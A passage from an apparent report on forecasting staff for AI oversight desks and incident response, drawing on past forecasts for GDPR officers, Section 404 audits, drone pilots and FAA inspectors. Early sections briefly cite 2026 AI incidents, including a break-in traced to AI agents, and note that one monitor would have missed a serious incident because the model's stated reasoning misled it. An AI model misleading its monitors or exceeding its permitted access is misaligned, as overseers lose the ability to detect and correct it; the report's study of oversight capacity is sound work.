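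Severity levels also show why an average is a bad guide to the size of the larger group. A hypothetical company might have the following incidents in a year.

| Severity | Incidents | Hours for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Medium | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| High | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The total is 5,600 hours, or 3.3 FTE, and one incident accounts for 89% of it. Finishing the work on that incident within four weeks would take 31 people. Employing all of them as full-time responders would make little sense, so the company could train engineers in other teams and agree in advance who would release them, as Anthropic had to do on a larger scale.

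The company must also decide whether to prepare for two serious incidents at once. If serious incidents happen independently and average one a year, the chance that a second starts during the four weeks of the first is about 7%. Many companies would accept that risk and keep a reserve for one incident.

### When incidents share a cause

This 7% applies only if the incidents are unrelated, and those of 2026 were often related. A shared cause can produce several incidents at once, as when one power cut stranded many robotaxis. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, in environments mistakenly connected to the internet. OpenAI's responders had to deal with Hugging Face, a user's account at a second company, an application on a third company's platform and attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

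Incidents that happen months apart can also reach responders at the same time. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found its first three cases. The fourth dated from January. The Medicare incident was likewise found in the review that followed the Hugging Face incident. Once people know what to look for, they tend to find several old cases within weeks, and they have to investigate each one and notify whoever was affected.

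Four high-severity incidents at 5,000 hours each would need 125 people for four weeks, and the company has 31 in reserve. Some of the work would overlap, since one fix might cover all four. If each incident after the first took half as long, the total would fall to 12,500 hours, but the company would still need 78 people, two and a half times its reserve.

Outside help may run short at the same time. METR, which has trouble hiring researchers, investigated OpenAI's incident and then agreed to investigate Anthropic's. Two companies that each list METR as their reserve are partly counting the same people. Similarly, if several companies rely on one AI model to read their logs and its provider blocks the task or withdraws the model, they will all need human readers at once.

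### Gaps in reporting and estimates of frequency

The staffing formula depends on the number of incidents as well as the hours spent on each, and both figures are unreliable. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, examines the reporting rules in the EU and US states. Although several jurisdictions already require reports, it finds that the public learned of recent incidents mainly through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A planner who counted only the reports California requires would therefore miss an incident that occupied teams at two companies.

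OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, so the EU could count the incident without learning how many hours of work such incidents take.

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, better identification of the agents responsible and rules on which records developers must keep. It proposes trialling legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and following up to make sure developers fix the failures. These measures would improve estimates of how often incidents occur, but regulators and investigators would need staff to carry them out.

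Unreported cases may take less work than reported ones, so staffing needs may not rise in proportion to the number of cases missed. Suppose an organisation records 12 serious incidents a year at 500 hours each, which takes 3.5 FTE, and overlooks 60 near misses that would take 20 hours each to investigate. Including the near misses raises the number of cases sixfold but the staff needed only to 4.2 FTE. If a planner multiplied all 72 cases by 500 hours, the estimate would be 21 FTE, five times the staff needed.

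A change in the reporting rules could also create a false trend. If near misses became reportable in January, the organisation's count would rise from 12 to 72 in a year even if its systems behaved the same way. A better monitor could also raise the count next year, even if there were fewer incidents. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts gives some assurance that it has not missed many serious cases, but one type of monitor it tested would have missed its most worrying incident, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. To distinguish a change in incidents from a change in detection, a company would have to run the new monitor on the previous year's records, which it can do only if it has kept them.

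## Past staffing forecasts and what happened

It takes years to find out whether a staffing forecast was right. Three older forecasts and their outcomes are well documented: those for the data protection officers that a European privacy law requires, the work American companies must do to check their financial controls, and the pilots who fly the US Air Force's drones. All three forecasts were too low, though by how much depends on what one counts as the outcome. The best-known comparison between forecast and outcome is sometimes unfair to the forecaster.

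### Data protection officers in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires some organisations to have a data protection officer, who advises them on privacy law, monitors whether they follow it and deals with the regulator. The requirement applies to every public authority except the courts, and to any company whose core activities involve monitoring people, or processing sensitive data about them, on a large scale. One officer may serve several organisations.

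When the European Parliament passed the law in April 2016, the IAPP estimated that it would require at least 28,000 officers. The association based this estimate on official statistics about companies and public employees.

| Who would need officers | How the IAPP reached the number | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies outside finance | A share of each industry | 11,790 |
| Financial institutions | All of them | 7,226 |
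| Life insurers | All of them | 535 |
| US companies | Those in Safe Harbor, a scheme for handling European data | 4,500 |
| Public bodies | 19 million employees ÷ 1,000 per body ÷ 5 bodies per officer | 3,800 |

The rows add up to 27,851, which the IAPP rounded to 24,000 private and 4,000 public officers. For the first row, it assumed that all large information and communication companies would need an officer, and that up to half of those in transport, hospitality and professional services would too. In other industries, it counted only companies with at least 5,000 employees, about 15% of the large ones. It left out small and medium-sized companies, although it expected many of them to need an officer.

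Three years later, in *Study*, Fennessy (2019) collected figures from regulators in 12 countries, where 376,306 organisations had registered a data protection officer. She estimated a total of 500,000 for the European Economic Area, using the number of companies in each remaining country, so about a quarter of the total is extrapolation. The estimate is about 21 times the IAPP's 2016 forecast for Europe, which was about 23,500 without the US companies. The IAPP (2019) acknowledged that it had significantly underestimated the demand.

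The IAPP's forecast was too low partly because it overestimated the size of public bodies. It assumed that they had as many employees on average as a large private company, so it allowed for only 19,000 public bodies in the whole EU. By April 2019, 16,000 in France alone had registered an officer, according to *GDPR at One Year* (Fennessy, 2019). The law sets no minimum size, so even a town council needs an officer. If the IAPP had assumed 100 employees per body instead of 1,000, its method would have given 38,000 officers for the public sector alone.

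But public bodies made up only 31% of the French registrations and 35% of the Italian ones, so most of the excess must have come from private organisations, presumably the smaller companies that the IAPP had left out.

### Registrations, people and full-time posts

The 21-fold error comes from comparing officers with organisations, which can share an officer. The 51,866 French organisations shared 17,905 officers, or one for every 2.9 organisations. In Ireland, 1,185 organisations had a little over 900 officers, or one for every 1.3. About 200,000 of the registrations were German, and Germany required data protection officers before the GDPR, so many of those posts were probably not new.

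| What to count as the outcome | Number | Compared with the forecast of 23,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 500,000 | 21 times |
| People, if all countries shared officers as in Ireland | 380,000 | 16 times |
| People, if all countries shared officers as in France | 173,000 | 7 times |
| People outside Germany, sharing as in France | 104,000 | 4 times |

The last row slightly understates the IAPP's error, because its forecast of 23,500 included officers for German companies. France and Ireland may also be unusual. Still, the forecast was probably too low by a factor of 4 to 16, a serious error but smaller than the headline figures imply.

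The number of people overstates the labour if many do the job part-time. In a survey described by Pfeifle and Heimes in *Study*, four in ten companies planned to give the role to their existing head of privacy, and half planned to appoint someone from that person's team or train another employee. Fewer than one in ten expected to hire or contract someone from outside. If the average officer spent one day a week on the role, 173,000 people would amount to about 34,500 FTE, only about one and a half times the forecast. Nobody seems to have measured the hours, so the error in FTE is unknown.

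The number of registrations also differs from the number of organisations that needed an officer. The Irish regulator planned to remind public bodies that had not yet registered one, so the count missed some organisations that needed an officer. Others may have appointed one out of caution, without being legally required to. After Fennessy published the total, people asked the IAPP how many organisations should have registered, and it could not say.

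The date of the count also matters. French registrations rose 31% in less than four months, from 39,500 at the end of 2018 to 51,866 in mid-April 2019. Austria had 4,754 registrations in 2018 and only 353 in the first months of 2019. Checking the forecast at the end of 2018 would therefore have given a fairly complete picture in Austria but a misleading one in France.

### A second forecast on the same foundation

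Pfeifle and Heimes extended the estimate to the whole world, apparently later in 2016, although the IAPP has since dated their work to 2017. They doubled the number of US companies to 9,000 because a survey suggested that only half of those covered by the GDPR had joined Safe Harbor. They then assumed that other countries would need officers in proportion to their trade with the EU. The United States accounted for 17.1% of that trade, so each percentage point represented about 526 officers. This gave 7,568 officers for China and 3,068 for Russia.

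At that rate, all the EU's trading partners would need about 52,600 officers. Adding the 23,500 in Europe gives roughly 76,000, close to the published figure of 75,000. Trade is a doubtful guide here, because a country can sell Europe a lot of gas without processing much data about Europeans. Keeping the original figure for Europe was a larger problem. Europe was the only place where Fennessy could later check the forecast, and nobody has a comparable count for the rest of the world.

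In a strict sense the IAPP was right both times, because it had described 28,000 as a minimum and the second study's headline gave the figure as "at least 75,000", although the text below it gave "as many as 75,000". But a minimum is a poor basis for a staffing plan. The IAPP called its assumptions conservative, which is sensible if the aim is to avoid exaggerating demand. Training providers and employers need to avoid running out of qualified people, so for them the cautious assumption would have been a higher number.

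### Checking financial controls under Section 404

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and an independent auditor to attest to that assessment. Like the proposed AI audits, the law combined internal checks with outside review before anyone had settled how much checking would be enough.

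The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, published its forecast with the final rule in the Federal Register (2003). It expected the managers' assessment to take each company an average of 383 hours a year. Across about 13,600 annual reports, plus a few hours for each quarterly report, that came to 5.4 million hours, or about 3,200 FTE. The SEC valued employees' time at $200 an hour and outside professionals' at $300, for a cost of $91,000 per company.

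The 383 hours are an average over three years. The SEC assumed the work would fall by 75% after the first year, as companies finished writing up their controls and managers gained experience. Its forecast therefore implies 766 hours in the first year and about 190 in each of the next two. A company that hired for the average would have had half the staff it needed in the first year, even if the forecast had been correct.

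Companies had told the SEC that an earlier version of its estimate was too low, and CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the agency received so many complaints that it had to recalculate. Intel thought the earlier version was too low by a factor of at least 100. The SEC replied that few critics had offered figures of their own, and that none of those figures could be applied to companies of every type and size. The agency also had some reason to discount the complaints, because companies that dislike a rule benefit from making it look expensive.

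### What the controls cost

Staff at the SEC (2009) surveyed finance executives between December 2008 and January 2009, when the cost was already widely considered unexpectedly high. Companies subject to both parts of Section 404 reported a mean cost of $2.87 million for the year before a set of reforms in 2007, which is 32 times the forecast. That figure includes an average of $821,000 in fees for the auditor's attestation, which the SEC had left out of its estimate. Without those fees, the cost is about $2.05 million, still more than 22 times the forecast.

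At $225 an hour, the average implied by the SEC's rates, $2.05 million would pay for about 9,100 hours, or 5.4 FTE per company. The true number of staff was lower because some of the money went on things other than labour. The forecast was 383 hours, or 0.23 FTE.

The companies in this group were also larger than average. The SEC had forecast an average for companies of all sizes and had warned that large ones would need much more time. A few very expensive cases also raise the mean; the median total cost, including audit fees, was $1.19 million. The factor of 22 therefore overstates the forecast's error.

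The forecast was also too low for small companies, though by much less than for large ones. The SEC had predicted a cost of $91,000, but expected companies with revenue below $100 million to need only about 100 hours a year, or $22,500 at the same rates. Companies that only had to provide the managers' assessment, which were mostly small, reported a median cost of $111,000 before the reforms. That is about five times the forecast for small companies, or two and a half times if they were in their first year, when the SEC expected double the average work.

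The expected 75% fall in the work is harder to check, because many large companies had complied for several years before the survey. Costs declined with experience, but even after the reforms, the mean cost for companies subject to both parts fell by only 19%, and these companies expected a total fall of 29% by the following year. SEC staff found that some of the initial fixed costs recurred every year.

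The 2007 reforms changed how much work the law required in practice, though the duty stayed in force. The SEC issued guidance for managers and approved a new standard for auditors, and more than half of the respondents who answered questions about the reforms said costs had fallen as a result. Some of the earlier work was therefore probably more than the law needed. A forecast made in 2003 could not have allowed for standards that regulators had not yet written, and anyone estimating the staff needed for AI audits today has the same difficulty.

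The SEC excluded the auditor's attestation because it counted only the work that its own rule created. The Act itself imposed the attestation requirement, and a separate body was responsible for the auditing standard. The SEC stated the exclusion openly and noted that the omitted cost might be substantial. Its figure was suitable for a regulatory form but incomplete as a guide to how many accountants and auditors the country would need, because it left out the auditors.

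### Pilots for the Air Force's drones

The US Air Force had to forecast how many drones it would keep in the air and how many pilots each would need. This was something like staffing an oversight desk at all hours, with people in the United States operating aircraft overseas. GAO's *Air Force* (2014) records both forecasts.

A 2006 defence review forecast that the Predator, one of the Air Force's drones, would fly 21 round-the-clock patrols by 2010. By 2007, commanders had already requested more than that. The Air Force was flying 44 patrols in 2010 and 65 in 2013. The 2010 and 2013 figures cover all its drones, so they somewhat overstate the forecast's error.

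A workload study in 2008 set the number of pilots at ten per patrol. The study covered the time pilots spent on missions but left out launching and landing the aircraft, safety evaluations and support for the commander. The study acknowledged that there had not been time to capture every task. Air Force officials later told GAO that ten was probably too few, but updating the number had not been a top priority.

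The Air Force calculated that it needed at least 1,600 pilots for 65 patrols, including commanders, headquarters staff and people for training. A planner who multiplied the 65 patrols by the crew ratio of ten would have hired 650, about 40% of the requirement. Planners could make much the same mistake with the 43 robotaxis per remote agent that Waymo reports.

In practice, squadrons seldom had ten pilots per patrol, usually having between 7 and 8.5 and at times only 6. A patrol takes 168 hours a week, so each pilot flies an average of 16.8 hours if there are ten pilots and 28 if there are six. If a pilot has 32.7 productive hours a week, as in the earlier examples, having six per patrol leaves each pilot less than five hours for briefings, training and everything else. Pilots in all ten of GAO's focus groups said they had little chance to develop their skills.

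### How the shortage continued

The Air Force met the extra demand partly by extending the assignments of pilots from crewed aircraft, calling up reservists and moving instructors into operational units. Moving instructors helped immediately, but it prolonged the shortage because they were no longer training new pilots. In 2012 the Air Force held the number of patrols at 57 for a time while it rebuilt its training units, much as Anthropic later froze its training environments to clear a backlog.

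By December 2013 the US Air Force had 1,366 drone pilots, about 85% of the 1,600 it said it needed. Only 249 of them had joined as drone specialists, and 42% were pilots of other aircraft on temporary assignment. The Air Force recruited 110 new specialists that year against a goal of 179. Officials blamed the shortfall on potential recruits' limited understanding of the job and a lack of recruiters who had done it. Some people in the Air Force also looked down on flying from the ground.

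The vacancy figures understated the shortage because the requirement was too low. If the omitted tasks had justified 12 pilots per patrol instead of ten, the total need would have been about 1,730, and the same 1,366 pilots would have filled 79% of it. By 2016 the Air Force was about 200 pilots short, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017), and pilots on temporary assignment from other aircraft filled 37% of the positions. No other Air Force career field relied as heavily on temporary staff.

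A third report, GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), compares the numbers of staff required, authorised and assigned, which roughly mean staff needed, posts funded and people in post. Since 2016, the Air Force had had fewer drone crew members than authorised posts. It needed still more people to fully apply its policy of giving units regular periods away from combat to train and take leave.

The same report describes a separate error at the main training unit. The Air Force had based the number of instructor posts on a 49-day course from 2009, but the course had since grown to 83 days. If teaching work grows in proportion to course length, a unit with 100 instructor posts would have needed 169. The unit could not fill even the posts it had, and officials temporarily shortened the training to cope.

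Correcting the forecasts did not by itself end the shortage. By 2020 the Air Force had followed six of the seven recommendations from GAO's first report, including the one to update the crew ratio, but had not acted on the one about promotions. An accurate number helps a planner request the right posts, but the Air Force still had to persuade people to take them and to stay.

### Forecasts that came close or look too high

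Some companies forecast their own work under Section 404 much better than the SEC did. The association Financial Executives International surveyed 83 companies in May 2003, and they expected to spend an average of about 6,000 staff hours each. In its next survey, companies expected about 15,000, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2004). Euromoney put the second forecast at just under $2 million per company, covering 12,000 hours of internal work, 3,000 hours of external work and $590,000 in additional audit fees.

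The second forecast is below the mean of $2.87 million that SEC staff later found and well above the median of $1.19 million, whether or not the $2 million includes the audit fees. It was therefore too high for a typical company in the SEC's survey. The two surveys covered different companies in different years, so the closeness may be partly luck. More likely, the forecast was close because the companies had begun preparing for the new rules and understood the tasks better. Their first forecast had also been wrong, by a factor of 2.5 compared with their own later figure.

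GAO's evidence suggests that the Air Force's crew ratio was too low, even though the study called for ten pilots per patrol and squadrons managed with seven or eight. The ratio omitted some of the pilots' tasks, and the squadrons lacked time for training.

An organization can fill its posts and still leave staff undertrained, as the US Army did with its drone pilots. It filled more than 100% of its drone pilot posts from 2012 to 2015, so by staffing alone it would have looked better prepared than the Air Force. But in 2015, 61 of its 73 drone units flew less than half of the 340 hours a year that the Army had set as a minimum for training. An Army review found that drones had more mishaps than its other aircraft, and officials said that gaps in training had contributed.

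### Why the record contains mostly failures

Documented cases like these overrepresent large forecasting errors, and probably underestimates, because people seldom commission a report about a forecast that turned out to be right. Members of Congress asked GAO to examine drone pilots after the pilots' workload had risen sharply, and the SEC's study followed years of concern about costs.

Suppose that of 100 staffing forecasts, 30 are much too low, 30 are much too high and 40 are about right. Investigators examine half of the first group, because shortages cause complaints, but only a tenth of the second and a twentieth of the third. They publish 20 reports, and 15 of them describe an underestimate. A reader of those reports would think that three-quarters of forecasts are too low, although as many were much too high as much too low.

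Forecasts that are too high are also harder to recognise than ones that are too low, because a shortage produces queues, overtime and missed deadlines that outsiders can see. An office that hires 20 people when 12 would do can review more cases or review them more slowly, and everyone will still look busy. If the office can't recruit all 20, the surplus posts will appear in its records as vacancies.

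Vague forecasts can't be checked against what happened. The IAPP's more recent prediction of "hundreds of thousands" of AI governance professionals may turn out to be much too high, but it is too imprecise for anyone to show that. Its forecast for data protection officers looks worse in hindsight mainly because the association published its assumptions and then went back to check.

Forecasters' motives don't reliably predict whether their estimates will be too high or too low. The SEC understated the cost of a rule it proposed, as a regulator might be expected to do. But the IAPP, which certifies privacy professionals and might be expected to overstate demand for them, understated that demand several-fold.

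The US Paperwork Reduction Act offers a way to get a fairer sample. Agencies have to estimate the hours that new reporting requirements will take and submit the estimates for review, whatever happens later. A researcher could pick some of them at random and measure the actual hours. Until somebody does the same for staffing forecasts, the cases above are evidence of how errors arise and how large they can become, but a planner can't use them to work out how much to add to an ordinary estimate.

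### Sorting the errors

All three forecasts failed partly because they left out people or tasks. Such omissions are easy to miss because the rest of the calculation can be correct. The IAPP's arithmetic was sound for the organisations it included, and the Air Force study may have timed the missions accurately. The EU's early estimate for AI oversight has a related weakness, since it bases staff numbers on the price of a system without counting cases.

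Handling time was the other source of very large errors. It was the main source in the Section 404 forecast, and it also affected the Air Force's instructors, whose course had grown by 69% while the number of posts stayed the same. Errors like the Air Force's may be more common, because an accurate estimate can become wrong as the job changes.

The choice of unit can make a forecast error look larger or smaller than it is. In France, the count of data protection officers falls by almost two-thirds if it covers the officers themselves instead of the organisations they serve. Errors in the choice of unit are usually the easiest to correct because they require a clearer definition but no new theory of demand.

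Under the SEC's assumptions, companies that staffed for the average workload instead of the peak would have had half the staff they needed in the first year of Section 404. The drone patrol planners, by contrast, underestimated the volume of work. Demand rose and stayed high, so extra cover for short surges would not have been enough.

Hiring failures were smaller in percentage terms than errors in estimating the requirement, which could be several-fold. The Air Force had 85% of its required pilots in 2013, but the shortage lasted for years because pilots take about ten months to train and instructors were also in short supply. Skill shortages are the hardest to quantify because a headcount counts trained and untrained pilots equally.

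| Forecast | Method | Outcome | Assumption that failed | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 data protection officers, 23,500 of them in Europe | Shares of large companies and public bodies | 500,000 organisations in Europe, with perhaps 173,000 to 380,000 officers | Leaving out smaller organisations would not matter much | Scope, unit counted |
| 75,000 officers worldwide | Each country's trade with the EU | Already exceeded in Europe; no worldwide count | The figure for Europe was about right | Scope |
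| 383 hours a year per company for Section 404 | Consultation with companies and accountants | Roughly 9,100 hours' worth of spending at larger companies, without audit fees | The work was modest and would fall by 75% after a year | Handling time, scope, average for peak |
| 21 drone patrols by 2010 | Defence review | 44, counting all types of drone | Demand would keep to the plan | Volume |
| 10 pilots per patrol | Workload study | Usually 7 to 8.5 in post, with a need probably above 10 | Omitted tasks would not matter, and recruits would come | Scope, hiring and attrition |
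| Instructors for a 49-day course | Course programme from 2009 | An 83-day course | The course would stay the same length | Handling time |
| Full staffing of Army drone units | Posts to fill | Over 100% filled, but 61 of 73 units far below the training goal | People in post would be ready to fly | Specialist skills |

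## Methods for better forecasts

Many of the forecasts in the last section failed because planners never measured an important input or left out part of the work. An organisation can avoid some of these errors by timing the work on a small scale before it hires. It can allow for the rest by using ranges, records of earlier forecasts and reserves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects US airlines and runs the country's air traffic control, has tried several of these methods. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have reviewed the FAA's staffing models several times since 2006.

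### Timing the work in a pilot

In a pilot, an organisation runs an AI system on a small share of its work and records how long people spend on the cases that reach them. These records replace guesses about handling time, which was the least accurate input in the Section 404 forecast. The timings should cover everything a case requires, including consulting colleagues and writing up the decision. Staff also need to log work that isn't tied to a particular case, such as training.

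The FAA's staffing models for safety inspectors have lacked good data on how long tasks take. The National Research Council's *Staffing Standards for Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2007) found that many of the key numbers in the FAA's model at the time came from expert judgement that nobody had checked against data. The FAA introduced a new model in 2009, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Reliable Model for Determining the Number of Flight Standards* (2013) reported that it still took its task times from a 2008 survey. The new model also omitted the hours inspectors spend managing designees, the outside people who carry out some safety checks for the FAA.

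The FAA hoped to get better task times from its timesheet system, but the research centre that designed the model doubted that the timesheets were detailed enough. The National Research Council had already questioned their use for this purpose, because the FAA had designed such systems mainly to track resources. A company's timesheets may have the same problem. A planner can't tell from an entry of "six hours, AI review" how many cases the person handled or how hard they were, so a pilot project should log the start, end and type of each case.

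Timings also go out of date. The model the FAA used to set its 2024 controller staffing target relied on task times from 2015 for the centres that guide aircraft between airports, and from 2008 for control towers. Oversight staff may get a new AI system every few months, so a planner would need to repeat the timings much more often. The FAA's experience is good evidence that poor task times make a forecast unreliable. Nobody seems to have compared staffing forecasts made with and without a time study, so it is unknown how much a time study improves them.

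### The oversight desk with ranges

The example company in the section on queueing needed 36 employees to review 1% of its agents' 100,000 daily actions at six minutes a case. Before a pilot, its planner might know only that the escalation rate is between 0.5% and 3% and the handling time is between 4 and 12 minutes.

At the low end, 500 cases a day at four minutes each require 33 hours of review, an offered load of 1.4. The square-root rule gives three people on duty, which requires about 16 employees in total. At the high end, 3,000 cases a day at 12 minutes each require 600 hours, a load of 25. That requires 30 people on duty and about 155 employees in total.

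| Escalation rate | Handling time | People on duty | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 minutes | 3 | about 16 |
| 0.5% | 6 minutes | 4 | 21 |
| 1% | 4 minutes | 5 | 26 |
| 1% | 6 minutes | 7 | 36 |
| 1% | 12 minutes | 12 | 62 |
| 3% | 6 minutes | 17 | 87 |
| 3% | 12 minutes | 30 | about 155 |

The escalation rate adds the most uncertainty to this estimate. If handling time stays at six minutes, the estimate varies from 21 to 87 employees across the range of escalation rates. If the escalation rate stays at 1%, it varies only from 26 to 62 across the range of handling times. Doubling either input has the same effect on the load, so the escalation rate matters more only because the planner knows less about it.

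A range of 16 to 155 is too wide to put in a budget, but the planner can say how likely different values are. Suppose the middle value of each input has a 50% chance and each extreme 25%, and the two inputs vary independently. Then there is about a 63% chance that 36 employees would be enough, an 81% chance for 62 employees, and a 94% chance for 87. A manager who sees only the 36 wouldn't know that the chance of a shortage is more than one in three.

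The inputs probably aren't independent. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts spent longer on each, so a low escalation rate may come with a long handling time. That would make both ends of the range less likely.

A pilot should therefore measure the escalation rate first. If it narrowed only that rate, to between 0.8% and 1.2%, the company would need 21 to 72 employees. Narrowing only handling time, to between five and seven minutes, would give a range of 21 to 97. Narrowing both would give 26 to 46.

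A pilot can estimate the escalation rate from relatively few cases. If the true rate is 1%, 10,000 actions produce about 100 escalated cases, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. A pilot on 5% of the agents' work would reach 10,000 actions in two days. It should still run for several weeks, because two days could miss busy periods and software updates. Agents can also fail together, which makes a short sample less reliable than this calculation implies.

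The pilot must also include a random sample of actions that the system did not escalate. If people check 300 of these and find no faults, the true rate of missed faults could still be as high as 1%, or about 990 a day. Sending these faults to the desk would double its caseload and raise the staff needed from 36 to 62. The 300 checks take about 30 hours at six minutes each, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take ten times as long.

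### Correcting a forecast with past results

A planner who overlooks a task will omit it from both the low and the high estimate. Reference-class forecasting tries to correct this kind of error by setting aside the new project's details and looking at how similar projects turned out. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg adapted it from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg attributes bad forecasts to optimism and to deliberate misstatement by people who want a project approved.

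*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) describes the method in three steps. The planner collects similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and decides where the new project belongs in it. Suppose a company has staffed ten AI deployments, and the ratios of staff needed to staff forecast were 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.0. A new forecast calls for 20 people. To have enough staff in eight cases out of ten, the company would multiply by 1.8 and plan for 36.

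The best-known test comes from British public works. The UK Treasury made the method compulsory for its large projects in 2003, after finding that costs had exceeded estimates by an average of 38%. Park found that the average overrun afterwards was 5%. The UK was also 12% above its target for the probability of finishing projects within budget, while the United States, which had not adopted the method, was 17% below. The study covered 107 projects in all.

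An overrun can shrink because the estimate rose, even if the project costs the same. A project that costs £138 million has a 38% overrun against an estimate of £100 million, but a 5% overrun against an estimate of £131 million. A more accurate estimate is still useful for staffing, where the aim is to know the number in advance. The evidence is also incomplete, because individual records of the older British projects no longer existed and Park had to use the average from an earlier Treasury review.

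*The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, however, concludes that the method does not make cost estimates more accurate. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, note that questions remain about its validity and where it applies. Park lists further objections, including that planners may become more optimistic if they expect someone to correct their figures, and that larger budgets tend to get spent.

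Flyvbjerg and Kahneman also disagreed about whether the method could correct deliberate underestimates. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where political motives were the main cause of error, but Kahneman thought it could help there too, provided an independent agency checked the figures. Government departments that want a new rule approved have a motive to understate how many staff it needs, so if Kahneman is right, another body should choose the past projects for comparison and apply the correction.

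For AI oversight, the main obstacle is the lack of past projects. The failed forecasts described earlier were investigated because they had failed, so they can't fill this gap. A British update, *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, extended the method to schedules and benefits and collected data on operating costs, which are closer to staffing than construction costs are. An organisation could start its own record now, with separate entries for forecasts made before and after a pilot, since the later ones should need less correction.

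### Reserves for surges

The FAA calculates how many controllers each facility needs on every day of the year, then bases its staffing plan on the day that is busier than 90% of the others. Traffic is heavier than that on about 36 days a year, and on most other days the facility has people to spare. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) considers the FAA's general approach worth keeping. The 90% rule suits ordinary peaks in traffic but would help little in a surge like the one in the queueing example, when cases arrived at ten times the usual rate for an hour.

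For that kind of surge, a planner can work out the reserve from the backlog and a deadline:

extra people = backlog × handling time ÷ deadline − people normally free

The example surge left 347 cases that take six minutes each, or 34.7 hours of work. Clearing them in four hours takes 8.7 people. On average, 2.8 of the seven people on duty are free, so the company needs six more. Filling six extra posts around the clock would take about 31 employees. Training six people from other departments for one day every three months would take only about 0.1 FTE, but they might not be available at three in the morning.

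A company can't count overtime as a reserve if its staff already work it every week. The National Academies found that air traffic controllers worked a lot of overtime even at facilities that weren't short of staff, possibly because of inefficient scheduling. Their 2014 report, *The Federal Aviation Administration's Approach for Determining Future Air Traffic Controller Staffing*, had already recommended a better scheduling tool as a priority, but by 2025 the FAA had not put one into general use. Before a company adds people for surges, it should check whether a better rota would free some of its existing staff.

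Because AI companies' accounts of their incidents lack headcounts, the backlog in this formula has to come from a scenario that somebody invents.

### Hiring and attrition

A correct staffing requirement doesn't tell a manager how many people to recruit, because some employees will leave and some recruits won't complete their training. A simple model allows for both:

recruits = (staff needed − staff in post + expected departures) ÷ share who complete training

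Suppose the oversight desk has 20 employees, will need 36 in a year's time and expects two to leave. If 80% of recruits complete the training, it has to recruit 23 people. A manager who recruited only 16 people, the difference between 36 and 20, would be about five short at the end of the year.

Departures also affect the desk once it is fully staffed. If 9% of its 36 employees leave each year, it must recruit about four people a year. If 30% leave, it must recruit about 14, and with six months of training it will usually have seven trainees on the payroll who can't yet review cases alone.

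When staff take years to train, hiring must start well before they are needed. The FAA loses about 9% of its controllers a year, and recruits take at least 4.8 years on average to qualify fully at a centre that guides aircraft between airports. If such a centre had no trainees and began recruiting today, it would lose over a third of its controllers before the first recruit qualified. The National Academies say the FAA must hire at least three years ahead of traffic. Reviewers of AI output presumably need much less training, but a three-year forecast of their workload is also much less certain than one of air traffic.

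The model should also include leave and other duties. The FAA multiplies the number of controllers it needs on a day by an "availability factor", which serves the same purpose as the relief factor. It raised the factor from 1.76 to 1.82 in 2023, mostly because of a new parental leave benefit, according to the National Academies. The increase adds about 3% to the staff needed for the same traffic. At 1.82, a round-the-clock post with three eight-hour shifts needs about 5.5 employees, compared with the 5.1 assumed in the earlier examples. The seven-post desk would therefore need 38 or 39 employees instead of 36.

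### Comparing the forecast with what happened

The FAA's new model for inspector staffing produced six estimates of the shortage between 2010 and 2013, ranging from 389 to 935 employees in a workforce of about 4,000. The estimate fell from 935 in August 2012 to 430 five months later.

Changes at single offices were even harder to believe. The model estimated that the office overseeing Delta Air Lines had 44 people too many in July 2011 and 63 too few six months later. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General blamed much of this on bad data. At 8 of 28 offices, inspectors had left airports that an airline no longer served in a database used by the model. At the office overseeing American Airlines, the recorded number of captains fell by 30% when inspectors corrected a figure that nobody had updated for years.

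Planners can check a forecast before they know whether it is right by comparing it with the previous one and explaining any large difference. The FAA model's estimate for one office changed by 107 people in six months, which should have made someone look for the cause. FAA officials said the model had at least revealed database errors they hadn't known about.

The unreliable estimates also affected budgets. For 2012, the FAA asked Congress for 112 more positions when the model showed a shortage of 463. For 2013, it asked for none when the model showed a shortage of 389. The model estimated that one office was 34 inspectors short. Managers there generally agreed, and inspectors said they couldn't carry out enough inspections to assess risk properly. The FAA hadn't investigated whether that shortage was real because it didn't trust the model.

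FAA (2022) reported that it had fully or partly implemented most of the 25 recommendations from the 2006 review, with better data and a simpler formula. This does not show whether the forecasts became accurate. The National Research Council had warned that nobody could test a staffing model unless it predicted what would happen when an office was understaffed. For example, a model that estimates an office needs 50 inspectors should also predict which inspections the office would miss with 40.

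The same problem arose with air traffic controllers, for whom two models gave very different staffing targets for 2024. The FAA's traditional method, which starts from traffic, gave 12,242. A method the agency developed with the controllers' union, which starts from a survey of facility managers, gave 14,633. The National Academies could not determine which was more accurate. They thought the traditional method might allow too little time for training and other duties, and that the joint one most likely allowed too much. They recommended keeping the traditional method and adjusting its results with a structured survey of facilities.

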